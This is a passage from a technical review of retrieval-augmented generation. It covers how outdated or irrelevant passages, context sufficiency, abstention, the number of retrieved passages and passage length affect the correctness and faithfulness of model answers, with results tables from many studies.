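$$\text{poisoning rate}=\frac{\text{questions answered correctly without the passage but not with it}}{\text{questions answered correctly without the passage}}$$

On the medical questions, the rate was 30% for Llama 3.1 8B and 37% for Qwen2.5 7B when the prompt only presented the old document. It rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. For each model, the added instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

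Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, the rate in medicine was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 85% for Qwen2.5 72B. The four open models had their lowest rates in software, at 17% to 35%. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of the 83 medical answers it had gotten right. That result probably also reflects an instruction to follow the document, so it isn't the error rate of an ordinary search assistant.

Under the same instruction, six open models each gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions when they received a current document, including nearly all the questions they had previously gotten wrong. The models were good at following documents, which helped or hurt depending on the document they received.

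An answer that repeats abandoned medical advice from its only passage is misleading, even though it is fully faithful to that passage. Cao and colleagues call this error a temporal hallucination, although the model did not make up the advice. Developers often tell a model to rely on its passages to make its answers more faithful, as Bal and Puhan did in their medical system. Ahmed and colleagues found that this kind of instruction can make answers less correct when the passages are old.

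Giving the model dates helped surprisingly little. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document fixed and varied only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the advice was still valid in one version and superseded in the other. They measured how far the model's answers responded:

$$\text{gap}=\text{share of old answers while the advice is valid}-\text{share of old answers after it changes}$$

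Four models scored between 0.04 and 0.14, where a perfect score is 1, when the prompt gave only dates. When the prompt also stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B scored 1.00, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.94 or 1.00 depending on the format. Two smaller models scored only 0.18 to 0.42.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a date can show that advice is old but not that anyone has replaced it. To succeed with dates alone, a model must already know about the change. Stating when the advice expired provides that information. Even so, for a search system, a publication date is a poor substitute for information about whether a passage is still valid.

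### Answers that draw on the wrong passages

An ordinary faithfulness score gives full credit for a claim from an irrelevant or outdated passage. Sorodoc and colleagues used their annotators' labels to build a stricter measure, the relevance-aware factuality score, or RAF:

$$\text{RAF}=\frac{\text{answers that address the question and rest entirely on relevant passages}}{\text{all answers}}$$

GPT-4o judges whether each answer addresses the question by comparing it with one written by a person. It then checks every sentence that needs evidence against the relevant passages, and a single unsupported sentence fails the answer. An answer with nine of its ten claims supported could score 90% for faithfulness but fail here, so RAF values look low beside RAGChecker's claim-based scores.

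The table shows how the results change as the requirements become stricter.

| Model | Fully supported by any passages | Fully supported by relevant passages | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 74.5% | 68.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.1% | 67.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.1% | 57.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 56.2% | 52.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.5% | 51.8% | 48.9% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest share of fully supported answers, but about 13 percentage points of that share depended on passages outside the relevant set. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figure was nearly 17 points. Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that the models tend to summarize whatever they receive instead of selecting what is needed to answer the question.

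The next table gives RAF by how quickly the answer changes and by the share of relevant passages in the context.

| Model | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Static | Under 33% relevant | 33–66% relevant | Over 66% relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 51.7% | 60.5% | 65.3% | 43.9% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.8% | 61.2% | 61.5% | 43.2% | 64.1% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.8% | 54.1% | 55.6% | 36.6% | 58.2% | 67.9% |
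| GPT-4o | 45.7% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 38.7% | 56.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.4% | 51.2% | 46.6% | 33.9% | 53.1% | 65.7% |

Four of the models did 9 to 14 points worse on fast-changing questions than on static ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost the same on both. Scores differed more by the share of relevant passages, with a gap of more than 29 points for every model between the lowest and highest groups. However, these groups contain different questions, and a question with few relevant passages may be difficult for other reasons. The two patterns may also overlap, since the annotators more often found the evidence for fast-changing questions inadequate.

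*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), which used expert evaluation, reports that giving models 16 retrieved passages lowered the factuality of responses by 6.0% for GPT-4o and 1.0% for Llama 3.1. Statements that cited relevant passages were factual 97.1% of the time for GPT-4o and 93.8% for Llama 3.1, compared with 96.4% and 85.0% for statements without support from any passage. GPT-4o thus had little to gain from relevant passages on these questions, while irrelevant ones could still cause errors.

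The models in GaRAGe date from 2024. *RefusalBench* (2025) includes a test based on GaRAGe with some newer models, and its RAF scores run from 83.4% for o4-mini to 95.9% for GPT-4o. These scores are much higher than those in GaRAGe, but they cover only the questions that each model answered. GPT-4o answered only 49, compared with 357 for Nova Premier, so part of GPT-4o's apparent improvement may come from leaving the harder questions unanswered.

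### Relevant passages that don't settle the question

A passage can be current and on topic but leave out the fact the user needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer to the question. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas as well as in France. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

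The definition does not require the answer to be true. This lets a system check for sufficiency before anyone knows the right answer, but an outdated passage can also count as sufficient. In the Orrin Freight example, the 2023 article that names Peter Holm as head of the company would be sufficient by itself, even though Ines Duarte has replaced him.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, 63 with sufficient context and 52 without. The models responded as follows.

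| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

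The models declined to answer about half or more of the questions with insufficient context, but they gave many wrong answers. They did not always answer correctly even with sufficient context, so better search alone would not remove every error.

To analyze larger sets, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether the context was sufficient, which it did with 93% accuracy on the hand-labelled questions. They tested 452 FreshQA questions with text from the web pages that the benchmark lists as evidence, yet 22.6% of the contexts were still insufficient. GPT-4o answered 89.1% of the questions correctly with sufficient context and 44.1% with insufficient context. Some of the correct answers given with insufficient context came from memory, and others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passages filled one gap in what the model knew and the model supplied the rest.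 Such answers are correct but at least partly unfaithful, the reverse of the outdated-advice problem.

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested incomplete evidence more directly, with questions about company filings, economic surveys and US housing programs. The researchers took the passage that contained the answer and either deleted the answer or reworded the passage by translating it into another language and back. If a model could answer without any passage, it had to remain correct whatever it received. If it couldn't, it had to answer when the passage contained the answer and otherwise say that the information was unavailable. GPT-4.1 met this standard in 43.8% of cases, and the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, in 50.6%. These averages combine deletion with rewording, and the altered passages did not state outdated answers, so we can infer little from the scores about how the models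 handle outdated evidence.

RARE also requires a model to give an answer it learned in training when the passage lacks that answer. Other tests would penalize this. The MTRAG benchmark, for example, gives full credit for declining. When facts change over time, answering from memory is riskier than declining, because the answer may be out of date.

### When should the model decline?

In GaRAGe, annotators found that 427 of the questions had too little evidence for a good answer. GPT-4o declined 31.1% of these, the highest rate of any model tested, and Mistral declined 5.2%. No model declined more than 3.3% of the questions that had enough evidence. When evidence was insufficient, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined about twice as often in Joren and colleagues' hand-labelled test as in GaRAGe. GaRAGe asks for long answers, which may make it easier for a model to write something related to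 the question even though the central fact is missing.

Passages can also make a model less likely to decline questions. In Joren and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieval but only 18.6% with it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o it barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop is desirable because passages often supply the answer, but models also become more likely to answer when the passages don't contain the information needed.

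Newer reasoning models have a similar problem outside retrieval. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that leading models declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. Some models recognized in their reasoning that something was missing but answered anyway.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it decline less often and give more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 20% of them. On a set of multi-step questions, the original model declined 11.8% of the time and answered wrongly 59.4% of the time. When the replaced answers came from examples with insufficient context, the fine-tuned model declined 2.2% of the time and answered wrongly 74.8% of the time.

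Joren and colleagues got better results from a separate step that decides whether to answer. It predicts the risk of error from the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and withholds the answer if that risk exceeds a chosen threshold. It does not decline whenever the context is insufficient, because models often answer correctly in such cases. A stricter threshold means fewer answers but a higher share of correct ones. Compared with using the model's confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label improved accuracy among the answered questions by up to 10%, though it made no difference on one combination of model and dataset.

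Missing evidence is probably easier to handle than misleading evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* cites a 2026 study by Setiawan in which telling small models to decline worked well when evidence was absent but not when it was misleading. An outdated passage is misleading evidence. The old article on Orrin Freight answers the question directly, so a model that declines only when information is missing would still answer.

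## How does the number of passages change correctness, faithfulness and helpfulness?

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that the context contains the evidence for the answer, but it also adds more distractors and outdated passages. In some experiments, answers keep improving up to the largest number of passages tested, while in others they get worse after five or ten. Sometimes one score rises while another falls.

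Seven experiments show the range of results. Two come from work described earlier. Vu and colleagues varied the number of Google results they gave GPT-4 for FreshQA questions, and Ru and colleagues varied k in their RAGChecker tests. Three more use fixed collections of documents. *RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses texts on military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (Li and Iwata, 2026) uses the syllabuses of 97 courses at a Japanese university. *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 860 essays by five modern Chinese writers.

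The last two papers deal with very long inputs. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched long interaction histories in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, and Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched long documents with tables and figures in *VistaTree*. Cheng and colleagues set a token budget instead of k. Their passages are about 100 tokens long, so budgets of 2,000 to 26,000 tokens correspond to roughly 20 to 260 passages.

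| Study | Task | Model | Range of k | Measures and direction as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | FreshQA, with Google results | GPT-4 | 1–15 | Strict accuracy rises from 61.4% to 77.6% |
| Ru and colleagues | Writing, finance and AI research | GPT-4, Llama 3 70B | 5–20 | Faithfulness rises from 88.1% to 92.2%, F1 from 51.7% to 53.4%; context precision falls |
| Gao and colleagues | Technical and military texts | Gemma 3 4B | 1–10 | Faithfulness slips, answer relevance rises, correctness peaks at 3–5 |
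| Li and Iwata | Course syllabuses | RakutenAI 7B | 1 to above 10 | Faithfulness falls after 10, answer relevance is stable, refusals of unanswerable questions decline |
| Wu and colleagues | Essays | GLM-5.1 | 5–15 | Correctness rises from 54.8 to 61.4; precision falls from 20.8% to 9.9% |
| Bao and colleagues | Long interaction histories | GPT-4o-mini | 1–120 | Accuracy is low at 1, flat from 5 to 60, and low again at 120 |
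| Cheng and colleagues | Long documents | Qwen3-VL 8B | About 20–260 | F1 rises from 38.1 to 40.4; precision falls from 15.2% to 3.5% |

Of the seven studies, only Vu and colleagues' used a test designed around answers that change over time, and it measured neither faithfulness nor answer relevance. Gao and colleagues and Li and Iwata measured both, but on fixed documents. So none of the seven shows how faithfulness and helpfulness both change with the number of passages on time-sensitive questions.

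### The test on time-sensitive questions

Vu and colleagues gave GPT-4 between one and 15 passages, mostly short search snippets. The table shows the results under Strict grading, which requires every claim in the reply to be true and current. The last column shows the overall score under Relaxed grading.

| k | All | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never-changing | False premise | All, Relaxed |
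|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 40.0% | 55.2% | 87.3% | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 56.0% | 69.6% | 90.5% | 66.1% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 75.6% | 59.2% | 77.6% | 94.4% | 71.0% | 77.8% |
| 15 | 77.6% | 60.8% | 78.4% | 96.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Scores in every column rise with each increase in the number of passages, but most of the gain on fast-changing questions came between one passage and five. GPT-4 answered 50 of these 125 questions correctly with one passage, 70 with five, 74 with ten and 76 with 15. A difference of two questions is too small to show that 15 passages are better than ten. From one passage to 15, questions that take several steps to answer gained more (24.1 points) than single-step questions (14.9 points), probably because their evidence is more often spread over several pages.

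Among replies with a correct main answer, the share containing something false or outdated also fell, from about 9% with one passage to about 2% with 15. As before, this is only a rough guide to faithfulness.

When Vu and colleagues varied the number of passages, they also changed the kind of evidence GPT-4 received. For each question they collected up to ten web results, three related questions and three items from question-and-answer sites, plus any answer box or fact panel that Google displayed. They sorted everything by date and kept the newest k. With k = 15 they kept almost everything, while with k = 1 the model got only the newest item, whether or not it was the most relevant.

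In the Orrin Freight example, the newest of the four passages is the October notice about the warehouse in Gdańsk. A system that kept only the newest passage would discard the March press release that names Ines Duarte, so it would fail with one passage and succeed with two. A system that kept the most relevant passage would probably succeed with one. Part of the improvement between k = 1 and k = 5 may therefore come from making up for a poor choice of passage. Keeping the newest passages could also help when k is small, because it removes the oldest passages first and so keeps outdated ones out of the context.

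One comparison suggests that choosing items by date or by Google's ranking made little difference at k = 10. Using snippets without their sources or dates, GPT-4 scored 74.8% with the results in date order, 74.0% in Google's order and 72.4% in random order. The comparison applies to selection only if each order also determined which ten items were kept. Ten is also more than half of the candidates, and the choice matters much more when only one is kept.

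### What the extra passages contain

A search ranks the most promising passages first, so each additional passage is less likely to be useful. Wu and colleagues measured this directly, using quotations that mark the evidence each question requires. Their distractors are difficult because each writer returned to the same subjects in the same style. Multiplying the number of passages, k, by the share that are useful gives the average number of useful passages in the context.

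| k | Required evidence found | Useful share of passages | Useful passages | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.2% | 20.8% | 1.0 | 54.8 |
| 10 | 74.1% | 12.7% | 1.3 | 59.9 |
| 15 | 76.7% | 9.9% | 1.5 | 61.4 |

Raising k from 5 to 15 added ten passages, of which on average fewer than 0.5 were useful. GLM-5.1's correctness still rose by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers converted from a judge model's ratings of 0 to 3. The benefit of an occasional useful passage therefore outweighed any harm from the nine or so useless ones added with it.

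Wu and colleagues conclude that missing evidence is the main problem. Across five search systems and three levels of difficulty, correctness correlated at 0.96 with the share of evidence found and at −0.39 with the share of passages that were useful. The first correlation probably exaggerates the effect, because when a question draws on more documents, its evidence is harder to find and the question is also harder to answer. Even when given exactly the right quotations, GLM-5.1 scored 81.6 on questions that needed one document but 69.8 on those that needed three or more. The comparison across values of k is better evidence because it uses the same questions at every value.

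Finding more evidence does not guarantee a better answer. When Cheng and colleagues raised their budget to 26,000 tokens, the search covered 99.5% of the pages with evidence in a sample of 30 documents. But F1 on the full test rose by only 2.3 points. A second method, which also retrieves summaries, peaked at an F1 of 39.1 with 8,000 tokens and scored 38.9 with 26,000.

Irrelevant text is only one possible reason. A page counts as found if the context includes any passage from it, even one without the answer. About 45% of the evidence is in tables, figures or page layout, and text passages can lose some of this information. The same model scored 58.1 when it received images of only the right pages. That change both removed the irrelevant pages and restored the visual information, so the gap of almost 18 points can't be attributed to either alone.

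Ru and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Between k = 5 and k = 20, claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6%, but F1 rose by only 1.7 points. The models left much of the new evidence unused. At k = 20, their answers included 59.2% of the reference claims in the passages, and this share generally fell as the context grew.

### Why faithfulness rose in one study and fell in two

Ru and colleagues found that faithfulness rose by 4.1 points between k = 5 and k = 20, while the sum of the two noise sensitivities rose from 34.0% to 35.4%. We can use these figures and the relation given earlier between the scores to divide the answers' claims into three groups.

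| Claims in the answers | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with support from a passage | 54.1% | 56.8% |
| Wrong, with support from a passage | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Without support from any passage | 11.9% | 7.8% |

About a third of the rise in faithfulness (1.4 of the 4.1 points) therefore came from wrong claims that the passages supported, and the rest came from correct ones. "Wrong" again means absent from the reference answer, so some of these claims may be true.

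Some of the rise may also be automatic, since extra passages can only add support to an unchanged answer. Scoring the answers written at k = 5 against all 20 passages would measure this effect.

Two studies found the opposite trend. In Gao and colleagues' study, faithfulness declined slightly between one and ten passages. In Li and Iwata's, it stayed fairly level up to ten and then fell. Both used the RAGAS score, which is support-based like RAGChecker's, so the type of score can't explain the disagreement. The amount of text alone can't explain it either, because ten of Gao and colleagues' passages come to at most 8,000 tokens, not much more than the 6,000 in Ru and colleagues' largest context.

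Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. Gemma 3 4B and RakutenAI 7B are small, and both research teams suggest that irrelevant passages distracted them. In Ru and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 instead tended to rely on its own knowledge unless it was instructed to stick to the passages. Additional passages can support claims that GPT-4 would otherwise have made without evidence. Llama 3 70B was already very faithful, and its score rose less.

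But the questions differ too. Gao and colleagues generated each question from a single passage. For example, one asks what a reconnaissance team must do if it meets the enemy, and the answer (return to the release point) is in one line of an army manual. Once the search has found that passage, the others can at best repeat it. Ru and colleagues' questions need long answers, which averaged 18 to 20 claims for the AI research questions at k = 20. An answer of that length can use evidence from many passages. Since the small models also had the simple questions, we can't tell from these three studies whether model size or question type explains the different results.

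### How far the explanations have support

Researchers' conclusions can depend on the range of passage counts they test. Bao and colleagues tested the widest range on one set of questions. Their system retrieves the 128 passages closest to the question, each 256 tokens long, and a second model reranks them. The top k passages go to GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was 48.3% with 15 passages and within 1.3 points of that with 5, 10, 30 or 60. Compared with 15 passages, accuracy was 11.7 points lower with one and 14.6 points lower with 120.

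Increasing the number of passages from one to five helped, going from five to 60 had no apparent effect, and going from 60 to 120 did harm, so a researcher's conclusion would depend on the range tested. The drop at 120 came mainly from questions that require understanding the whole history or resolving conflicts within it. Such conflicts also arise when a context contains both old and new versions of a fact. At k = 120, the reranker discards only eight of the 128 candidates, so GPT-4o-mini received nearly everything the search returned, about 31,000 tokens.

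The benefit of a larger k also depends on how much evidence is still missing. With ten passages, Wu and colleagues' basic search had found 91.0% of the evidence for questions that needed one document, but 54.9% for those that needed two and 31.9% for those that needed three or more. Further passages can therefore add little evidence for the first group but a lot for the last. This fits with the early peak in Gao and colleagues' results, because all their questions needed only one passage.

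The quality of the search should also matter, because a better search finds the evidence at a smaller k, but there is little direct evidence for this. Removing the reranker lowered the score of Bao and colleagues' system by 3.9 points at its usual k of 15, which shows that ranking matters but not that it changes the best k. Ru and colleagues varied k with both a word-matching search and an embedding search, but the averages they highlight combine the two. Li and Iwata report that the decline in refusals differed between their three search methods, so the kind of irrelevant passage probably matters as well as the number.

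The evidence about model strength is better. Bao and colleagues also tested two models on conversations in which facts change, comparing 15 retrieved passages with the entire conversation.

| Type of question | GPT-4o-mini, 15 passages | GPT-4o-mini, everything | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 15 passages | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a stated fact | 97.0% | 93.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
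| Combining several facts | 19.0% | 10.0% | 21.0% | 59.0% |
| Tracking changes | 78.0% | 44.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Deleted facts | 26.0% | 16.0% | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Changes that alter other facts | 4.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 48.2% |
| Facts that no longer hold | 11.5% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Average | 39.3% | 29.3% | 43.2% | 63.2% |

When given the full conversation, the weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, lost ten points, while the stronger one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained 20. DeepSeek gained most on questions whose evidence was scattered across the conversation and nothing on simple recall. Besides adding text, the full conversation keeps every message in its original order, which may help with facts that change.

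Vu and colleagues' results come from a 2023 model, and a current model can probably handle more than 15 snippets. Caution is still needed because a larger k will often bring in more outdated passages, which misled even fairly recent models in the earlier results.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model's role by giving the same evidence to a second model. They compared two search systems that each found about 70% of the required evidence for questions that needed at least three documents. With GPT-4.1-mini, the system with the larger share of useful passages scored 68.1 and the other scored 56.7. With GLM-5.1, on the full set of questions, the scores were 52.1 and 44.1. Irrelevant text seems to have lowered both models' scores, perhaps GPT-4.1-mini's by a little more, but the comparisons also used different judge models and samples.

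For GLM-5.1, the order was reversed on questions that needed only one document. The system that returned far more irrelevant text scored 78.6 and the other scored 73.0, although both had found the same share of the evidence. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first system did better because it returned whole articles, whose surrounding text helped the model interpret the evidence. The number of irrelevant passages therefore doesn't fully measure how hard a context is to use.

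The choice of measure accounts for some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues scored one model's answers to the same questions on three measures, and each score changed differently as the number of passages, k, grew.

The correctness score may also fall for a reason unrelated to truth. A judge model compares each answer with a short reference answer written from one passage. Gao and colleagues found that by far the most common reason GPT-4o-mini's answers lost marks was that they were more specific than the reference, which affected 71.3% of all questions. A model given more passages tends to write a longer answer, and the additions can lower its score even if they are true. Gao and colleagues didn't repeat this analysis for Gemma at each number of passages, so it is unclear how much of the fall in correctness after five passages is real.

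### Why helpfulness and faithfulness can peak at different k

Faithfulness is a share of the answer's claims, while completeness, one part of helpfulness, depends on how many of the needed claims the answer includes. Suppose that an answer has n claims, that the passages support a share F of them, and that a larger context leads the model to add m claims, of which s have support. If the new passages don't change the support for the old claims, then

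$$\text{new faithfulness}=\frac{nF+s}{n+m}$$

This is lower than F whenever s/m is lower than F. The answer becomes less faithful if a smaller share of the new claims than of the old ones is supported, even if most of the new claims are supported and some are exactly what the user wanted.

Suppose the system can now retrieve more passages for the question about Orrin Freight, which has four reference claims. With k = 2, the model writes only that Ines Duarte is the chief executive and that she took office on March 2, 2026. With k = 6, it adds that she joined in 2015 and has a four-year appointment, both of which the passages support, and that she trained as an engineer, which they don't. With k = 12, it also copies two outdated claims from old articles, that she is the finance director and that the company employs 3,000 people.

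| k | Claims in the answer | Faithfulness | Precision | Reference claims included | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 6 | 5 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 89% |
| 12 | 7 | 86% | 57% | 100% | 73% |

Faithfulness is highest with two passages (k = 2), while F1 is highest at k = 6. The answer is complete from k = 6 onward. Faithfulness rises again between k = 6 and k = 12, even though the only change in the answer is two outdated statements copied from the passages. A developer who looked only at faithfulness would therefore prefer either 2 or 12 passages to 6, but 6 is better if users want a complete and current answer.

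Answer relevance, the usual proxy for helpfulness, is scored without reference to the evidence, so it can diverge from faithfulness. Gao and colleagues suggest that relevance rises with the number of passages because a broader context makes the model more likely to at least address the question. They also suspect that wordier models score higher on relevance. If more passages lead to longer answers, the added length could raise the relevance score while lowering the correctness score.

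Refusals have a similar effect. Li and Iwata point out that a correct "I do not know" may get a low relevance score because it doesn't resemble the question. Without any passages, their model declined 70 of 75 questions that the syllabuses could answer. On 25 other questions, which the syllabuses could not answer, it generally declined less often as k grew, even though none of the additional passages contained an answer. If those 25 questions counted toward relevance, replacing correct refusals with plausible made-up answers would probably have raised the score.

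This is a particular risk for time-sensitive questions. If the collection doesn't yet contain the current answer, a larger k can only add old articles that seem to answer the question. A model that would have declined to answer with two unrelated passages may then repeat an outdated answer from one of those articles.

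## For the same amount of text, are a few long passages better than many short ones?

Raising k usually makes the context longer as well, so most experiments on k can't separate the effect of more passages from the effect of more text. One way to separate them is to fix a token budget, B, and vary the length of each passage, L. The number of passages is then

$$k\approx\frac{B}{L}$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a system can give the model four passages of 500 tokens or 20 passages of 100. If the question is who heads Orrin Freight, the two contexts might contain the following.

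| Source | Four passages of 500 tokens | Twenty passages of 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, March 2026 | Duarte became chief executive on March 2; the board appointed her for four years | Duarte became chief executive on March 2 |
| Staff profile, 2024 | Duarte joined in 2015 and is finance director; last updated in May 2024 | Duarte joined in 2015 and is finance director |
| Trade article, 2023 | Peter Holm heads the company, which employs 3,000 people; published in June 2023 | Peter Holm heads the company, which employs 3,000 people |
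| Notice, October 2026 | The company has opened a warehouse in Gdańsk, with background on its Polish business | The company has opened a warehouse in Gdańsk |
| Sixteen other sources | Nothing | Among others, an October 2026 interview with Duarte as chief executive and a November report of 4,500 employees |

The long passages keep the four-year term and the dates that show two of the sources are old. They are also more likely to keep qualifications. For example, if a February announcement says that Holm will remain chief executive until March 2, a passage that ends before "until" supports the wrong answer.

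The short passages leave room for newer reports, which confirm Duarte's position and correct the number of employees. But they also leave room for more old articles, each with less text that could reveal its date. A system can label every passage with its source and date, but at 20 tokens each, the labels take up 80 tokens of the budget with four passages and 400 with 20.

### The same evidence among more documents

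Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the context length constant. They used 2,417 answerable questions from MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles. Their example question is about the average summer temperature in the state that hosted the 1904 Olympics. To answer it, a model has to combine three facts: the host city (St. Louis), its state (Missouri), and that state's average summer temperature.

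Each question comes with 20 paragraphs from different Wikipedia articles. Two to four contain the evidence, and the rest are distractors. The researchers reduced the 20 paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally only those with evidence. Whenever they removed distractors, they lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighboring text from the same articles until the total length matched the original. The evidence stayed at roughly the same position in the context.

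They tested a large and a small version each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2. Scores generally improved by 5% to 10% with fewer documents, though the effect was weaker in the small versions. Qwen2, however, scored about the same at every number of documents, and slightly higher with 8 and 10.

When the researchers used random Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors instead of related ones, the large models' scores rose as the number of documents grew. Levy and colleagues suggest that related but useless documents confuse the models. The filler may also contribute. With few documents, most of it comes from the same articles as the evidence and is on topic. Adding random paragraphs replaces some of this filler with text that a model can easily ignore.

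Filler of any kind seems to lower scores. The models did much better when they received only the evidence paragraphs, scoring from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.61 for Qwen2 72B. Without any documents they scored between 0.01 and 0.05, so they could have answered few of the questions from memory.

This is good evidence that splitting a context among more documents can make it harder to use. But every context already contains all the evidence, so the design measures only the harm from additional documents. In a real search, 20 short passages may include a fact that four long ones don't.

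The scores also don't measure faithfulness. They measure how many words the answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct answer from memory scores the same as one from the documents. All six models date from 2024, and one of the three model families showed no effect, so newer models may well be less sensitive to the number of documents.

### How passage size affects the search

Ru and colleagues doubled the passage length from 150 to 300 tokens in their RAGChecker tests. Claim recall rose from 70.3% to 77.6%, faithfulness from 91.2% to 92.2%, and F1 from 52.6% to 53.4%. The two noise sensitivities together rose from 34.5% to 35.4%. However, they kept k at 20, so the context also doubled, from 3,000 to 6,000 tokens. More text helped slightly, but the tests did not compare long and short passages with the same total amount of text.

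Their experiments allow one comparison at equal total length, between 20 passages of 150 tokens and ten of 300. They preferred the ten longer passages, especially for the easier questions on writing and finance. When context is limited, they advise using fewer, larger passages to improve context precision. They recommend more, smaller passages to reduce the errors that a model copies from its passages, or to make it use a larger share of the evidence.

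Part of the gain in context precision is automatic. Suppose the context contains two neighboring 150-token passages, and only one includes a reference claim. Context precision is 50%. Joining them into one 300-token passage raises precision to 100%, although the model receives the same text.

Longer passages can also bring in more errors along with the evidence. In Ru and colleagues' main tests of eight systems, 26% to 37% of the claims in the answers were wrong but supported by a relevant passage. Only 4% to 6% were wrong and supported by an irrelevant passage, though irrelevant passages made up 38% to 48% of the context. The researchers conclude that models tend to trust a relevant passage as a whole. Duarte's staff profile, for example, gives the correct joining date but an outdated job title, and a model that trusts the whole profile could repeat the outdated title.

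The best passage size for the search itself depends on the kind of answer. Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Chunk Size for Long-Document Retrieval*, tested passages of 64 to 1,024 tokens on six sets of questions. They recommend 64 to 128 tokens for short factual answers and 512 to 1,024 for questions that need broader context. When the search returned a single passage, SQuAD's short answers were easiest to find with 64-token passages, and TechQA's technical explanations with 1,024-token passages.

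These recommendations are also based on comparisons of unequal amounts of text, since one passage of 1,024 tokens is 16 times as long as one of 64. The study's results for up to five passages allow a fairer comparison. The last three columns of the table show how often the retrieved text contained the answer when its total length was 1,024 tokens. The figures are for Stella, one of two embedding models in the study.

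| Question set | Average answer length | Best size for a single passage | 4 × 256 tokens | 2 × 512 tokens | 1 × 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 3.9 tokens | 64 | 82.4% | 65.2% | 38.6% |
| NewsQA | 5.2 tokens | 512 | 86.8% | 78.7% | 52.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.8 tokens | 512 | 68.4% | 55.4% | 34.9% |
| COVID-QA | 11.1 tokens | 64 | 70.9% | 55.8% | 30.8% |
| NarrativeQA | 12.6 tokens | 1,024 | 17.0% | 13.6% | 10.7% |
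| TechQA | 46.9 tokens | 1,024 | 67.2% | 74.8% | 61.9% |

Four passages of 256 tokens did best on every set except TechQA, where two of 512 did best. The same settings did best with the other embedding model, Snowflake. So for most of these questions, several shorter passages work better than fewer long ones with the same total length, even where a long passage works best when only one is retrieved. Retrieving four passages gives the search four chances to find the right place instead of one.

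TechQA probably differs because a short passage can cut its long answers in two. If cuts fall at random and the answer has a tokens, the chance that a cut splits it is about

$$P(\text{split})\approx\frac{a-1}{L}$$

The chance that a passage boundary splits a 47-token answer is 72% with 64-token passages, 18% with 256-token passages and 4% with 1,024-token passages. For a four-token answer, it is only 5% even with 64-token passages.

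Bhat and colleagues measured only whether the search found the answer, and no language model had to use the passages. They also removed questions whose answer appears more than once in the document, so their results can't show whether a second source would have helped.

An embedding model may also favor short passages for the wrong reasons. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of texts for 250 questions. The models gave a higher score to a single sentence with the answer than to the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. They also preferred texts that put the answer first or repeated the name in the question. Longer passages probably score lower because the model compresses the whole passage into one list of numbers, so unrelated sentences dilute the evidence.

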